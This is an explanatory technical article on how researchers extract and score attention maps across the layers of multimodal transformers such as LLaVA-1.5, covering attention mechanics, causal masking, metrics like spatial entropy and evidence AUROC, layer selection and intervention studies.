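# Layer-wise emergence of object concepts in multimodal transformers and how to measure it

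## Where an object concept could appear in a multimodal transformer

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that converts an image and a text into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. Most chatbots that answer questions about photographs use one. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions in the sequence of vectors, using numerical weights that researchers can record. They can overlay the weights from one layer on the image as a heat map, called an attention map.

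These maps often change with depth. In early layers the weight may be spread across the whole photograph (a diffuse map), while in later layers it may be concentrated on the dog that the question is about (a focused map). People commonly take this change as a sign that the network has formed a concept of the dog, and say the concept "emerges" at a certain layer. Whether the maps support this conclusion depends on what one means by a concept, which part of the network the maps come from, and what else could produce the same pattern. One can work out some of this from the architecture, without running an experiment.

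### From 576 patches to an answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small open model used in much of the research on this subject. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language decoder. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. The decoder is Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's Llama 2.

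Suppose the photograph shows a brown dog and a red ball on a lawn, and the question is "What animal is on the lawn?" The software first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder then divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Implementations differ in how they prepare a photograph that is not square before resizing it. The original code pads it to a square, while users of Hugging Face's version have to request the padding, according to its *LLaVa* documentation. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a square crop instead. This choice determines which part of the photograph each cell of a later heat map covers.

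The encoder turns each patch into a vector and processes the 576 vectors together with a "class" vector that belongs to no patch. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the encoder has 24 layers and the decoder has 32. By default, LLaVA leaves out the class vector and takes its image features from the encoder's second-to-last layer, so a pattern that appears only in the encoder's final layer does not affect the answer.

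The connector, a small two-layer network, then converts each of the 576 vectors separately into a vector of the size that the decoder uses for words. These outputs are the image tokens. Because the connector does not mix them, each one still corresponds to one cell of the grid. An object that fills 2 percent of the square image covers about a dozen image tokens, which gives little resolution for drawing its outline.

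The decoder receives one sequence: a marker that opens the user's turn, the 576 image tokens, the question, and a marker after which the answer should begin. It processes the whole sequence layer by layer. After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary. Ideally, "dog" has the highest probability. The model appends the chosen piece to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next one.

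Other models use the same design with different numbers. InternVL3.5, for example, starts from a 32 by 32 grid and merges each 2 by 2 block of tokens into one, leaving 256 (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). LLaVA-NeXT, the successor of LLaVA-1.5, encodes several crops of an image separately and can pass 2,880 image tokens to the decoder in the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) uses. Layer numbers and token counts therefore need some conversion before they can be compared across models.

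### What happens inside a layer

The vector that the model holds at one position after a given layer is the hidden state of that position. In the notation of Neo and colleagues, layer $l$ updates the hidden state at position $i$ like this:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention and $f$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The layer adds both to the existing hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state at a patch of dog fur may therefore also contain information about the ball or the lawn. Its position in the grid shows where the vector started but is only a rough guide to what the vector now contains.

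Attention is where the mixing happens. Each layer of the decoder contains 32 attention heads, which work in parallel with separate learned weights. A head computes three shorter vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the receiving position with the key of each position it could draw on, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it passes along. For all positions at once:

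$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ contains a matching score for every pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. $M$ is a mask, discussed below. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In a simplified example, the final position, where the model produces its answer, can draw on only three image tokens, which show grass, a dog and a ball. Their scaled scores are 1, 3 and 0. The softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives about 2.7, 20.1 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 23.8. The weights are about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds the products, and sends the sum through one more learned projection to the final position.

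An attention map shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. If the dog's value vector were close to zero, the map could show a bright spot on the dog even though almost nothing moved from there. Each head in a layer also has its own map. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) reports 32 layers of 32 heads for this decoder, so a single text position has 1,024 maps. A single map for a layer is therefore either an average over its heads or a selection from them.

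### Three places where attention meets the image

The phrase "attention to the image" can refer to three different operations.

In the image encoder, both the query and the keys come from the image, and no mask applies, so every patch can draw on every other. An attention map from the encoder shows which patches supply information to a chosen patch or to the class vector. In LLaVA, these maps cannot depend on the question because it does not enter the encoder.

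When text attends to the image in the language decoder, the query comes from a word of the question, the final position, or a word of the answer that the model has already produced. The keys of interest come from the image tokens. People who describe attention as settling on the object in question are usually referring to these attention maps. The softmax also covers the text, so the weights on the image add up to less than 1, and their sum varies with the layer and the head.

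**In separate cross-attention layers.** Older two-stream models such as ViLBERT and LXMERT (both 2019) process the image and the text in separate stacks of layers, connected by layers in which the queries come from one side and the keys and values from the other. Related designs remain in use. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), which introduced the original LLaVA, mentions the gated cross-attention of DeepMind's Flamingo as an alternative to LLaVA's connector, and the medical model in *Location-Aware Pretraining for Medical Difference Visual Question Answering* (2026) has cross-attention to the image in every decoder layer. When a text query attends to the image in such a layer, its weights sum to 1 over the image alone, so raw weights from a cross-attention model are not on the same scale as those from LLaVA's decoder.

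Some information also passes between the image tokens inside LLaVA's decoder. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) points out that the decoder handles these tokens like words, so each can draw only on the tokens before it. Because they enter the sequence row by row, the top-left token receives nothing from the other patches at this stage, while the bottom-right token can receive information from all of them, an asymmetry that the encoder does not have.

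### Why the image tokens do not depend on the question

Causal masking lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Language models need it because they learn to predict the next word, and a position that could draw on later words would have access to the word it must predict. The mask $M$ in the attention formula enforces this. Its entry for a receiving position $s$ and a source position $t$ is 0 if $t$ is at or before $s$, and minus infinity if $t$ comes later. Since $e$ to the power of minus infinity is zero, later positions get a weight of exactly zero.

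In LLaVA-1.5's standard prompt, the image comes before the question, so at every layer an image token can draw only on image tokens and the fixed text before them. None of these positions receives information from the question in any of the 32 decoder layers, so the hidden states of all 576 image tokens are the same whether the question is about the dog or the ball.

In a transformer with causal attention, a prompt placed after the image cannot affect the image-token states. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* by swapping the prompts in two image-first models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, while keeping the sequence length fixed. The largest change in any image-token state was 0.0. When they put the prompt before the image, the states in deep layers did change.

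The order of image and text therefore needs to be checked for each model and experiment. The original LLaVA was trained on both orders, with the image placed randomly before or after the question in the first turn of a conversation. In a longer conversation, the tokens of an image introduced in the second turn can attend to everything in the first. In two-stream models whose image side also attends to the text, image representations can depend on the text regardless of order.

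In image-first models, the question therefore cannot affect how the decoder processes the image tokens at any layer. If the dog's image tokens come to represent "dog" at some layer, they would also do so if the question were about the weather. Only the later text positions can depend on the question, which they do by drawing on some image tokens more than others.

The dog's tokens also need not influence the final position directly. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues stress in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that attention is the only channel between positions in such a decoder. But information can pass through it in more than one step. The word "animal" in the question may receive information from the dog's tokens in one layer, and the final position may receive it from "animal" several layers later. The final position's attention map could then show no attention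 to the dog even though the dog determined the answer.

### Two senses of "emergence"

In machine learning, "emergence" often refers to what appears during training. Liu and colleagues use it that way in the LLaVA-1.5 paper, where a section on "emerging properties" reports, for example, that the model follows Chinese-language questions about images although all its image instructions were in English. One could study this kind of emergence for object concepts by saving copies of a model at several points in training and comparing them.

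Emergence here happens across the layers of a single trained model. A researcher passes one image and one question through the model once, then compares the hidden states or attention weights at layer 5 with those at layer 20. Each layer has its own weights, which stay fixed during the pass. Something absent at layer 5 and present at layer 20 therefore results from computation rather than learning, and the model repeats that computation for every input.

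The two senses can lead to different answers for the same object. Training the original LLaVA did not change the CLIP encoder's weights, so any object structure in that encoder's layers comes from CLIP's own training, before it was connected to a language model. Within a single forward pass, however, that structure may appear only at a certain depth.

"At layer 12" is also ambiguous in a model with two stacks. The decoder's first layer works on vectors that have already gone through nearly the whole encoder. Object information may therefore be present in the image tokens from the start, even if the map at that layer is diffuse. In that case, the change across decoder layers is in where the text positions draw from.

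### Four claims that one sentence can make

"An object concept has emerged at this layer" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What kind of measurement bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Attention lands on the object | Comparison of the attention map with an annotated outline of the object |
| Grouping | The hidden states represent the object's patches as belonging together | Comparison of hidden states for pairs of patches within one object and pairs from different objects |
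| Naming | A reader of the hidden states can recover the object's category | A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on hidden states, or the logit lens, which applies the model's final vocabulary layer to an earlier layer |
| Use | The answer depends on the object's representation | An intervention, such as removing the object's image tokens or blocking attention to them (attention knockout) |

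Location, naming and grouping are separable, so evidence for one does not establish the others. An attention head could attend mostly to a dog because it is the only dark thing on a bright lawn. Location would then hold, even if nothing in the hidden states distinguished a dog from a black suitcase. Naming could likewise hold without grouping. If two dogs of the same breed were lying side by side, a probe might recover "dog" from every patch of both, even though nothing in the hidden states marked which patches belonged to which animal.

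The gap between naming and use matters most in practice because it concerns errors. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "green" about a photograph of a red traffic light. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the hidden states lacked the information that the light was red, or contained it but the model failed to use it. A probe that recovers "red" from the image tokens would support the second explanation, although a probe can also succeed by picking up on cues that merely tend to accompany red lights. The same ambiguity can arise with an object's category.

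Researchers can observe location, grouping and naming without intervening in the model. To show that the model uses an object concept, they must show that its answer would have changed if, for example, the dog's tokens had been missing. Even a sharp heat map or an accurate probe cannot establish this alone, so researchers have to change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes.

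## Making and scoring an attention map for each layer

Attention maps are evidence about location, meaning whether attention lands on the object. To test this for the dog on the lawn, a researcher can run LLaVA-1.5 once, record the attention weights in each of the decoder's 32 layers, turn them into one map per layer, and compare each map with an outline of the dog. This involves several choices, which affect the result enough that two careful researchers could reach answers more than ten layers apart for the same model.

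### Choosing the text position

Each attention map is computed for one text position. For "What animal is on the lawn?", the researcher could use the end of the prompt, the word "animal", or the position from which the model produces "dog".

The end of the prompt suits studies that need a single map per question. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang et al., 2025) uses the last token of the input text, which is a full stop in its example, because causal masking prevents earlier tokens from drawing on the whole text. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2025) runs the model only as far as the first token of its answer. With either method, the length and wording of the answer cannot affect the map. Chat models insert a marker after the question, so the last token of the question and the last position of the prompt give different maps, and a paper should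 state which it used.

A word in the question has a more obvious link to the object. If the question mentions both the dog and the ball, the researcher can compare the map for "dog" with the map for "ball". But a word's map cannot reflect anything that comes after that word in the question. In "the dog next to the red ball", the map for "dog" cannot reflect the phrase "next to the red ball", so it cannot identify the right dog if the photograph contains two.

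The third option ties the map to a word the model wrote. Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-Modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, ask a model to describe an image and record its attention as it produces each noun. An off-by-one error is easy to make here, because the model produces "dog" from the position before "dog" and is already predicting the next word at the position that holds "dog". This option yields maps only for words in the answer, so if the model answers "cat", there is no map for "dog".

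Another option is to average the maps over the whole answer, as *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) does. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, but when the answer is a full sentence, it mixes the map for "dog" with the maps for "the" and "is".

In long answers, the token position from which a map is taken can greatly affect its values. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, studied three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They measured attention at seven points between the first reasoning token and the last answer token. Over that span, attention to the image regions needed for the answer fell by 53 to 91 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark. Some of this decline may reflect the growing text, since the attention weights have to add up to 1 over more positions. Still, maps taken from the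 end of such an answer would have much lower values in those regions than maps taken from the start.

### One head, a few heads or the average

The simplest way to reduce a text position's 1,024 attention maps to one per layer is to average the 32 heads in each layer, as Liu, Mann, Raghu and their co-authors all do. Averaging treats every layer alike and requires no decision about which heads to include, but it dilutes the maps of informative heads with those of the rest.

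Suppose an image has 16 patches and the object covers 4 of them. In one layer, 31 heads spread their weight evenly over the image, while one head puts 64 percent of its weight on the object. If all heads give the image the same total weight, the object receives 26 percent in the map averaged over all 32 heads, compared with 25 percent if every head spread its weight evenly. A reader of the heat map would probably conclude that this layer does not locate the object, even though one of its heads clearly does.

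Kang and colleagues therefore looked for individual heads, using 1,000 images from RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with phrases that each refer to one object. They left out the first two layers, which are known to behave differently, and every head that gave little total attention to the image. For each image, they listed the ten heads, among those left, whose attention formed the fewest separate clumps. They then ranked the heads by how often they were listed. The ranking did not use the annotated outlines of the objects, but the attention of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the outline of the right object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

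They call the top heads localisation heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best two are the 24th and 13th heads of the 14th layer. To produce a box, the method smooths the maps of the top three heads, adds them, keeps the patches above the mean and draws a rectangle around the largest region. On RefCOCO's validation set, 86.5 percent of these boxes were correct, meaning that their overlap with the annotated box was at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

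Using more heads did not help much. Kang and colleagues also passed the boxes to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a tool that turns a point or a box into an outline, and scored the overlap between its outlines and the annotated ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score rose from 70.3 with one head to 74.2 with three, but fell to 65.4 with five.

Cao and colleagues came to what looks like the opposite conclusion, that averaging over all heads works better than using any single head. Their method, attend-and-segment, averages attention over all heads in all layers, finds the patch with the most weight and passes that point to SAM. They tested it on DiffLMM, their variant of LLaVA-1.5 with an extra image encoder, and measured the share of annotated objects that the output matched in both wording and outline. The averaged map scored 46.6 percent. Single heads averaged 18.4 percent, with a standard deviation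 of 8.8, and the best scored 34.3.

These findings are compatible. Cao and colleagues chose 16 heads at regular intervals (heads 1, 9, 17 and 25 in layers 1, 9, 17 and 25), not by how well they locate objects. If only a handful of the 1,024 heads locate objects well, this sample probably misses them. The average therefore beats an arbitrary head, but it may or may not beat a carefully selected one. Comparing 86.5 with 46.6 does not resolve this, because the two papers use different tasks and scores.

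Attend-and-segment also tolerates dilution unusually well. In the example with 32 heads, each object patch has an average weight of about 0.066 and each background patch about 0.061. The difference is very small, but the maximum is on the object, and SAM needs only one point. When Cao and colleagues gave SAM the whole map instead, the score dropped from 46.6 to 36.5.

The head average is a reasonable default for comparing layers, but a flat average does not prove that no head in the layer localises the object. It helps to plot each layer's best head, chosen on other images, alongside the average. Localisation heads alone are a poor basis for this comparison because they occur in only a few layers.

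### From weights to a picture

The recorded row of weights covers the whole sequence, including the text. The researcher has to find the first image token and keep only the entries for the image tokens, of which LLaVA-1.5 has 576. Starting one token too early or too late shifts every patch sideways by one cell and moves patches at the edge to another row. The map still looks plausible, so it is worth checking the indexing with a simple image, such as one with a single object in a corner.

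The weights can be hard to get because fast implementations of attention do not keep them and slower ones can run out of memory. With 3,000 tokens, a decoder with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 18 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each. The row for a single text position takes only about 6 megabytes, so it makes sense to save that row and discard the rest after each layer. Liu and colleagues ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor with LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, so they took the maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The improvements in answers that they report for those two families were therefore obtained using another model's attention maps.

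The next step is to normalise the weights by dividing each one by their sum, so that the map adds up to 1. This makes the shapes of two maps comparable but removes information about how much total attention the image received. A head that gives the image 0.1 percent of its attention can then have the same map as one that gives it 80 percent. Averaging the heads before normalising, as Mann and colleagues do, lets heads with a lot of attention to the image dominate the result, while normalising each head first gives them all the same influence.

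Cao and colleagues add a subtraction. They noticed that some uninformative background patches draw attention whatever word the model is producing (such tokens are known as attention sinks). To remove this constant pattern, they compute the mean map over all output tokens and subtract it from the map for each word:

$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = A_i - \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} A_j$$

Here $A_i$ is the map for output token $i$, and $r$ is the number of output tokens. The subtraction raised the score from 44.1 to 46.6. It requires an answer of several words, because a one-word answer gives a map that is zero everywhere. It also produces negative values, so the map can't be scored with a measure that treats it as a set of proportions.

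Finally, the researcher arranges the 576 values in a 24 × 24 grid, enlarges it to the size of the processed image and reverses any padding or cropping. The enlarged map is still based on only 576 values, although interpolation makes it look smooth and detailed.

Some studies also clean up the map. Kang and colleagues apply a Gaussian blur, which raised the share of correct boxes in LLaVA-1.5-13B from 85.5 to 87.2 percent, though a stronger blur reduced it to 84.3 percent. When a patch's weight is more than ten times that of every neighbour, Liu and colleagues replace it with the neighbours' average. This filter removes isolated spikes, but it would also delete a distant ball that fills a single patch, so it is safer to score the original grid and use smoothing only for illustrations.

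Colours can also mislead, because plotting software often stretches each map so that its lowest value is dark and its highest is bright. A map with weights of 0.07 on the object patches and 0.06 on all others then looks identical to one with 0.16 on the object patches and 0.03 on all others. Maps from different layers therefore need a common colour scale.

### What to measure

Let $a_i$ be the original weight from the chosen text position to token $i$. The position can attend to $n$ tokens, of which $m$ are image tokens. $I$ is the set of image tokens, and $O$ is the subset of $I$ that belongs to the object.

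**Total attention to the image** is the sum of the weights on it:

$$S = \sum_{i \in I} a_i$$

Because images take up so many tokens, this number is hard to interpret alone. Relative attention per token, which Liu and colleagues use, divides the average weight of an image token by the average weight of all tokens. The weights add up to 1, so the average over all tokens is $1/n$, and

$$R = \frac{S/m}{1/n} = \frac{nS}{m}$$

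If a prompt has 576 image tokens and 64 others, and the image receives 54 percent of the attention, then $R$ is 0.6. Each image token gets only 60 percent of the average attention per token, and each other token gets 4.6 times the average. Kang and colleagues required a head in LLaVA-1.5-7B to have an average $S$ of at least 0.24 to count as attending to the image. If attention were spread evenly over these 640 tokens, $S$ would be 0.9, so a head can pass this test while still heavily favouring text.

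The remaining measures describe where the attention goes within the image. Most of them use the normalised weights $p_i = a_i/S$.

**Spatial entropy** measures how spread out the map is:

$$H = -\sum_{i \in I} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if all the weight is on one patch and reaches its maximum, $\ln m$, if the weight is spread evenly over all $m$ patches. The maximum is 6.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a model with 576 image tokens and 5.55 for one with 256, so entropies from different models need adjusting before they are compared, for example by dividing by $\ln m$. Alternatively, one can report $e^H$, the number of equally weighted patches that would have the same entropy.

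The **number of connected components** is a count of the separate bright regions. It requires a threshold for which patches to keep and a rule for which patches are connected. Mann and colleagues keep the patches that hold the top 30 percent of the attention, connect patches that share an edge and subtract 1 from the count, so that a single region scores 0. Kang and colleagues keep all patches above the mean and also connect patches that touch only at a corner, which tends to produce fewer regions.

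Kang and colleagues call their own measure "spatial entropy" as well, but it is an entropy over the sizes of these regions:

$$H_C = -\sum_{k} P_k \ln P_k, \qquad P_k = \frac{|C_k|}{\sum_j |C_j|}$$

$|C_k|$ is the number of patches in region $k$. One region gives 0 whatever its size, and two regions of equal size give 0.69. $H$ and $H_C$ are therefore not comparable, even when two papers use the same name for them.

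None of the measures so far uses the position of the object. The **object share** does:

$$P_O = \sum_{i \in O} p_i$$

If attention is spread evenly over the image, the object share $P_O$ equals the fraction of the image that the object covers, so a share of 0.3 is high for a ball but low for a dog that fills half the picture. Raghu and Pandev instead use an absolute measure, the sum of the original weights $a_i$ on the object, which equals $S \times P_O$. This value can fall because attention moves away from the object or because attention to the whole image decreases. If $P_O$ stays at 0.64 while $S$ drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the absolute value falls from 0.32 to 0.064 even though the shape of the map has not changed. Raghu and Pandev take the decline they found as a sign of disengagement from the evidence in particular, but they would also need the object share to distinguish this from a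 general loss of attention to the image.

**Evidence AUROC** is the probability that a random object patch has a higher weight than a random patch outside the object:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|O|\,|I \setminus O|}\sum_{i \in O}\sum_{j \in I \setminus O}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

The sums run over all pairs of one object patch and one outside patch. Each pair counts as 1 if the object patch has the higher weight and as one half if the weights are equal. Liu and colleagues' printed formula leaves out the term for ties, so it would give a map with equal weights everywhere a score of 0 instead of 0.5. Exact ties are rare in practice.

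Both measures that use the object depend on the annotation. Liu and colleagues mark a patch as evidence if any part of it overlaps an annotated box. A box around a dog also contains some lawn, so that lawn is marked as evidence too. For small boxes, the marked patches cover much more area than the box itself. A box of 20 by 20 pixels has the area of about two patches in LLaVA-1.5, but it overlaps four, six or nine, depending on its position.

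### An example with 16 patches

These measures are easiest to compare using a small invented example. The image is divided into a 4 by 4 grid of patches, and the object covers a block of 4 patches.

| Map | Weights | Entropy (nats) | Evidence AUROC | Object share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0625 on every patch | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.70 on one background patch, 0.02 on each other patch | 1.42 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
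| C | 0.16 on each object patch, 0.03 on each other patch | 2.44 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.07 on each object patch, 0.06 on each other patch | 2.77 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Map B is by far the most focused by entropy, equivalent to about 4 equally weighted patches, compared with about 11 for Map C. But only 8 percent of B's weight is on the object, because its bright spot is in the background. Map C has almost two thirds of its weight on the object, yet its entropy is nearly the same as that of Map A, whose weight is spread evenly. If B came from layer 5 and C from layer 20, someone who plotted only entropy would wrongly report that the object emerges at layer 5 and fades later.

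Map B has an AUROC of 22/48, or 0.46. Its 4 object patches and 12 other patches form 48 pairs. The 44 pairs with equal weights count as half each, and the 4 pairs that include the bright patch count as zero because the object patch has the lower weight. The score is barely below chance because AUROC uses only the order of the weights, so it would be the same whether the bright patch held 7 percent or 70 percent of the attention. The object share shows the problem with Map B much more clearly.

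Map D shows the opposite weakness. Its AUROC is perfect because every object patch gets slightly more attention than every non-object patch, but the map is nearly even. Its object share is 0.28, just above the 0.25 of an even map. A high AUROC therefore does not imply a focused map, so it is best reported together with the object share.

Counting regions does not distinguish B from C, because each has a single region after a cut at the mean, so $H_C$ is 0 for both. Map A has no patches above the mean, so Kang and colleagues' cut leaves it with no regions. Under Mann and colleagues' threshold, all 16 of its patches tie, and a program that keeps ties would find one large region and give this even map the score for perfect focus.

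Cleaning and normalising Map B would turn it into Map A. The bright patch in Map B has 35 times the weight of its neighbours, so Liu and colleagues' filter would replace its weight with the neighbours' average.

Real models can produce maps similar to Map B. When Kang and colleagues selected heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B only by low $H_C$, 31.3 percent of the boxes were correct. Selecting only by total attention to the image gave 23.9 percent, and using both criteria gave 87.2 percent. Applying both criteria but choosing the best heads separately for each image reduced the result to 67.4 percent. On a single image, a head's attention can form a neat cluster in the wrong place. The heads that consistently formed neat clusters over 1,000 images, while attending strongly to the image, turned out to be the ones whose attention follows the phrase.

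### Choosing a layer on separate data

Researchers often want one layer, or a small group of layers, to use in further experiments. If they pick the layer with the highest evidence AUROC and report its score on the same images, that score will be too high, because the layer came first partly by luck.

Suppose attention had nothing to do with the object in any layer, and each layer's average score varied around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the layers varied independently, the best of 32 would score about 0.54 on average. The best of 1,024 heads would score between 0.56 and 0.57. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer or head on one set of images and measuring its score on another, with no photograph in both sets, even with a different question.

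Liu and colleagues choose layers using 100 annotated examples, which they report is enough for stable results, and keep the top 10 percent of layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are layers 14, 15, 17 and 19. Raghu and Pandev also use 100 examples but take a block of six neighbouring layers around the peak. A block is less sensitive to small random differences between layers, though it can include mediocre layers. In their tests, the block was at layers 0 to 5 for two Qwen3-VL models and at layers 15 to 20 for GLM-4.6V-Flash, so layer numbers chosen for one model should not be reused for another.

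The examples used to choose layers should also resemble the intended use. Liu and colleagues chose theirs on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in photographs and the annotated region is often a word on a sign or package. The layers that best locate words may not be the best for locating objects such as dogs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the selected layers had an average AUROC of 0.89 on the TextVQA examples, while the finished maps scored 0.85 on average over four datasets. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from harder images rather than the selection, but the finished maps' score is the better one to quote.

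### Onset, peak and persistence

Once every layer has a score, "the layer at which the object emerges" can mean different things. The **peak** is the layer with the highest score. The **onset** is the first layer whose score passes a threshold, and **persistence** is the number of consecutive layers whose scores stay above the threshold. Liu and colleagues select layers by their peak scores, as do Raghu and Pandev. Onset and persistence have no standard threshold, so anyone who reports them has to fix one in advance and state it.

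The same curve can have different onsets and persistences, depending on the threshold and on how many consecutive layers must exceed it. For example, an invented eight-layer model has AUROC scores of 0.50, 0.66, 0.55, 0.61, 0.68, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.58. With a threshold of 0.60, the onset is layer 2. But the score falls below the threshold at layer 3, so one might require two consecutive layers above it, which moves the onset to layer 4. The peak is layer 6, and the persistence, counted from layer 4, is four layers. Raising the threshold to 0.70 moves the onset to layer 6 and reduces the persistence to two layers.

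Onset is useful for finding how early the model can locate an object, and the peak is a sensible place to extract a map. Persistence helps distinguish a lasting change from a brief one. A threshold based on the data is better than a round number. For example, the researcher can score each map against the outline from a different photograph and set the threshold clearly above the typical score for these mismatched pairs.

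An average over many images can also make a sudden change look gradual. If the score jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 at layer 10 for half the images and at layer 20 for the other half, the average rises in two steps, with a plateau at 0.7 in between. If the jumps are spread over more layers, the average rises smoothly, even though the score for each image still jumps. Computing the onset for each image and plotting the distribution of onsets avoids this problem.

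The choice of measure can shift the onset even more than the choice of threshold. Mann and colleagues track the change in spatial entropy from one layer to the next:

$$\Delta H^{(l)} = H^{(l)} - H^{(l-1)}$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they report that entropy drops by about 2.5 nats at layer 2, which reduces the equivalent number of patches by a factor of 12. Entropy then changes little for about 28 layers, and the map spreads out again at the end. (The caption of their entropy plot places the collapse by about 30 percent of the depth, closer to layer 10.) Liu and colleagues' AUROC for the same model, however, is highest between layers 14 and 19. The two groups used different questions and text positions, which may explain part of the gap. But the results need not conflict, since the 16-patch example shows that a map can become narrow long before it is on the object.

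Layer numbers also need checking because papers count them differently. Kang and colleagues' "L14" is the 14th layer, but Raghu and Pandev count from 0, so their layer 14 would be the 15th.

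## At which layers attention settles on objects

Researchers compared attention across layers before LLaVA existed. The two-stream models of 2019 usually received an image as a set of boxes from an object detector, so attention from a word to an image position was attention from a word to an object. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Weak Supervision Helps Emergence of Word-Object Alignment and Improves Vision-Language Tasks* that such models may not learn to match words with objects unless training rewards it. In 2022, Aflalo, Du and colleagues released *VL-InterpreT*, an interactive tool for plotting attention in each head and layer of a vision-language transformer.

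In LLaVA-1.5, attention settles on one object around the middle of the decoder, even though the decoder receives patches instead of detected objects. In other models, the layers that do this best are near the start or the end. Even within one model family, which layers are best depends on whether one measures how much attention the image gets or where in the image it goes.

### The middle layers of LLaVA-1.5

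Liu and colleagues compared layers using VisualCOT, a dataset of questions about images in which people have marked the region needed for each answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 give the image little attention and show no clear spatial pattern. In layers 16 to 26, attention concentrates on a few areas that mostly match the marked region.

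That description rests on three example images, and the scores suggest a more gradual change. On 100 examples from TextVQA, the evidence AUROC averaged 0.84 over all 32 layers and 0.92 over the four best. Even if every layer after the first 12 scored 0.92, the first 12 would need to average about 0.70 to produce the overall 0.84. So the early layers, whose maps look shapeless, already tend to give the marked region slightly more attention than the rest.

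The marked lettering in TextVQA may attract attention whatever the question is, simply because it stands out. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *VisiPruner* that the image tokens receiving the most attention in the shallow layers stay the same when the question changes, for example from what colour a dog is to whether there is a scooter.

In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 what type of plane a photograph showed. The answer depended on a "LAPE" logo on the aircraft. Attention to the logo grew with depth and peaked near layer 20, while an irrelevant part of the tail received high attention in every layer. The group then hand-marked the relevant region and an irrelevant, high-attention region in 1,000 TextVQA images. On average, attention to the relevant region rose gradually with depth, while attention to the irrelevant one stayed high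 throughout. The annotators chose the irrelevant regions for their high attention, which partly explains why it stayed high but doesn't explain the rise in attention to the relevant regions.

These studies only observe attention, but Fan and colleagues also tested whether the attention in each range of layers affects the answer. In layers 9 to 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they blocked attention to the 10 percent of image tokens that received the most. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 61.95 to 54.09 percent. Blocking the 10 percent that received the least left accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.93 percent. In the first two layers, blocking the most attended 10 percent had no effect.

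Image tokens stop mattering near the end of the model. When Fan and colleagues removed all image tokens from layer 20 onwards, accuracy on GQA dropped to 59.13 percent, but removing them from layer 26 onwards left it at 61.91 percent. A sharp attention map in layer 28 is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached its answer, at least for questions like those in GQA.

Several methods identify roughly the same layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, though papers describe them differently. Liu and colleagues call the layers that locate the evidence "deep", while Fan and colleagues call theirs "middle". But Liu and colleagues' four best layers are all in the middle third of the decoder, as are Kang and colleagues' best localisation heads.

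### Two ways of removing the image

Song and colleagues also ran an intervention, and their results conflict with Fan and colleagues'. Song's group set the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time, in seven models and on six sets of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply at a few layers, mostly among the first 20, and zeroing made little difference beyond layers 18 to 20. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and two other models, however, accuracy dropped again at a late layer, such as layer 29. Song and colleagues interpret this late drop as a "review", like a person glancing back at a picture before answering.

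A drop after zeroing at layer 3 may only show that the model still needed the image somewhere from layer 3 on, because later layers build on the zeroed states. It does not show that layer 3 itself takes information from the image.

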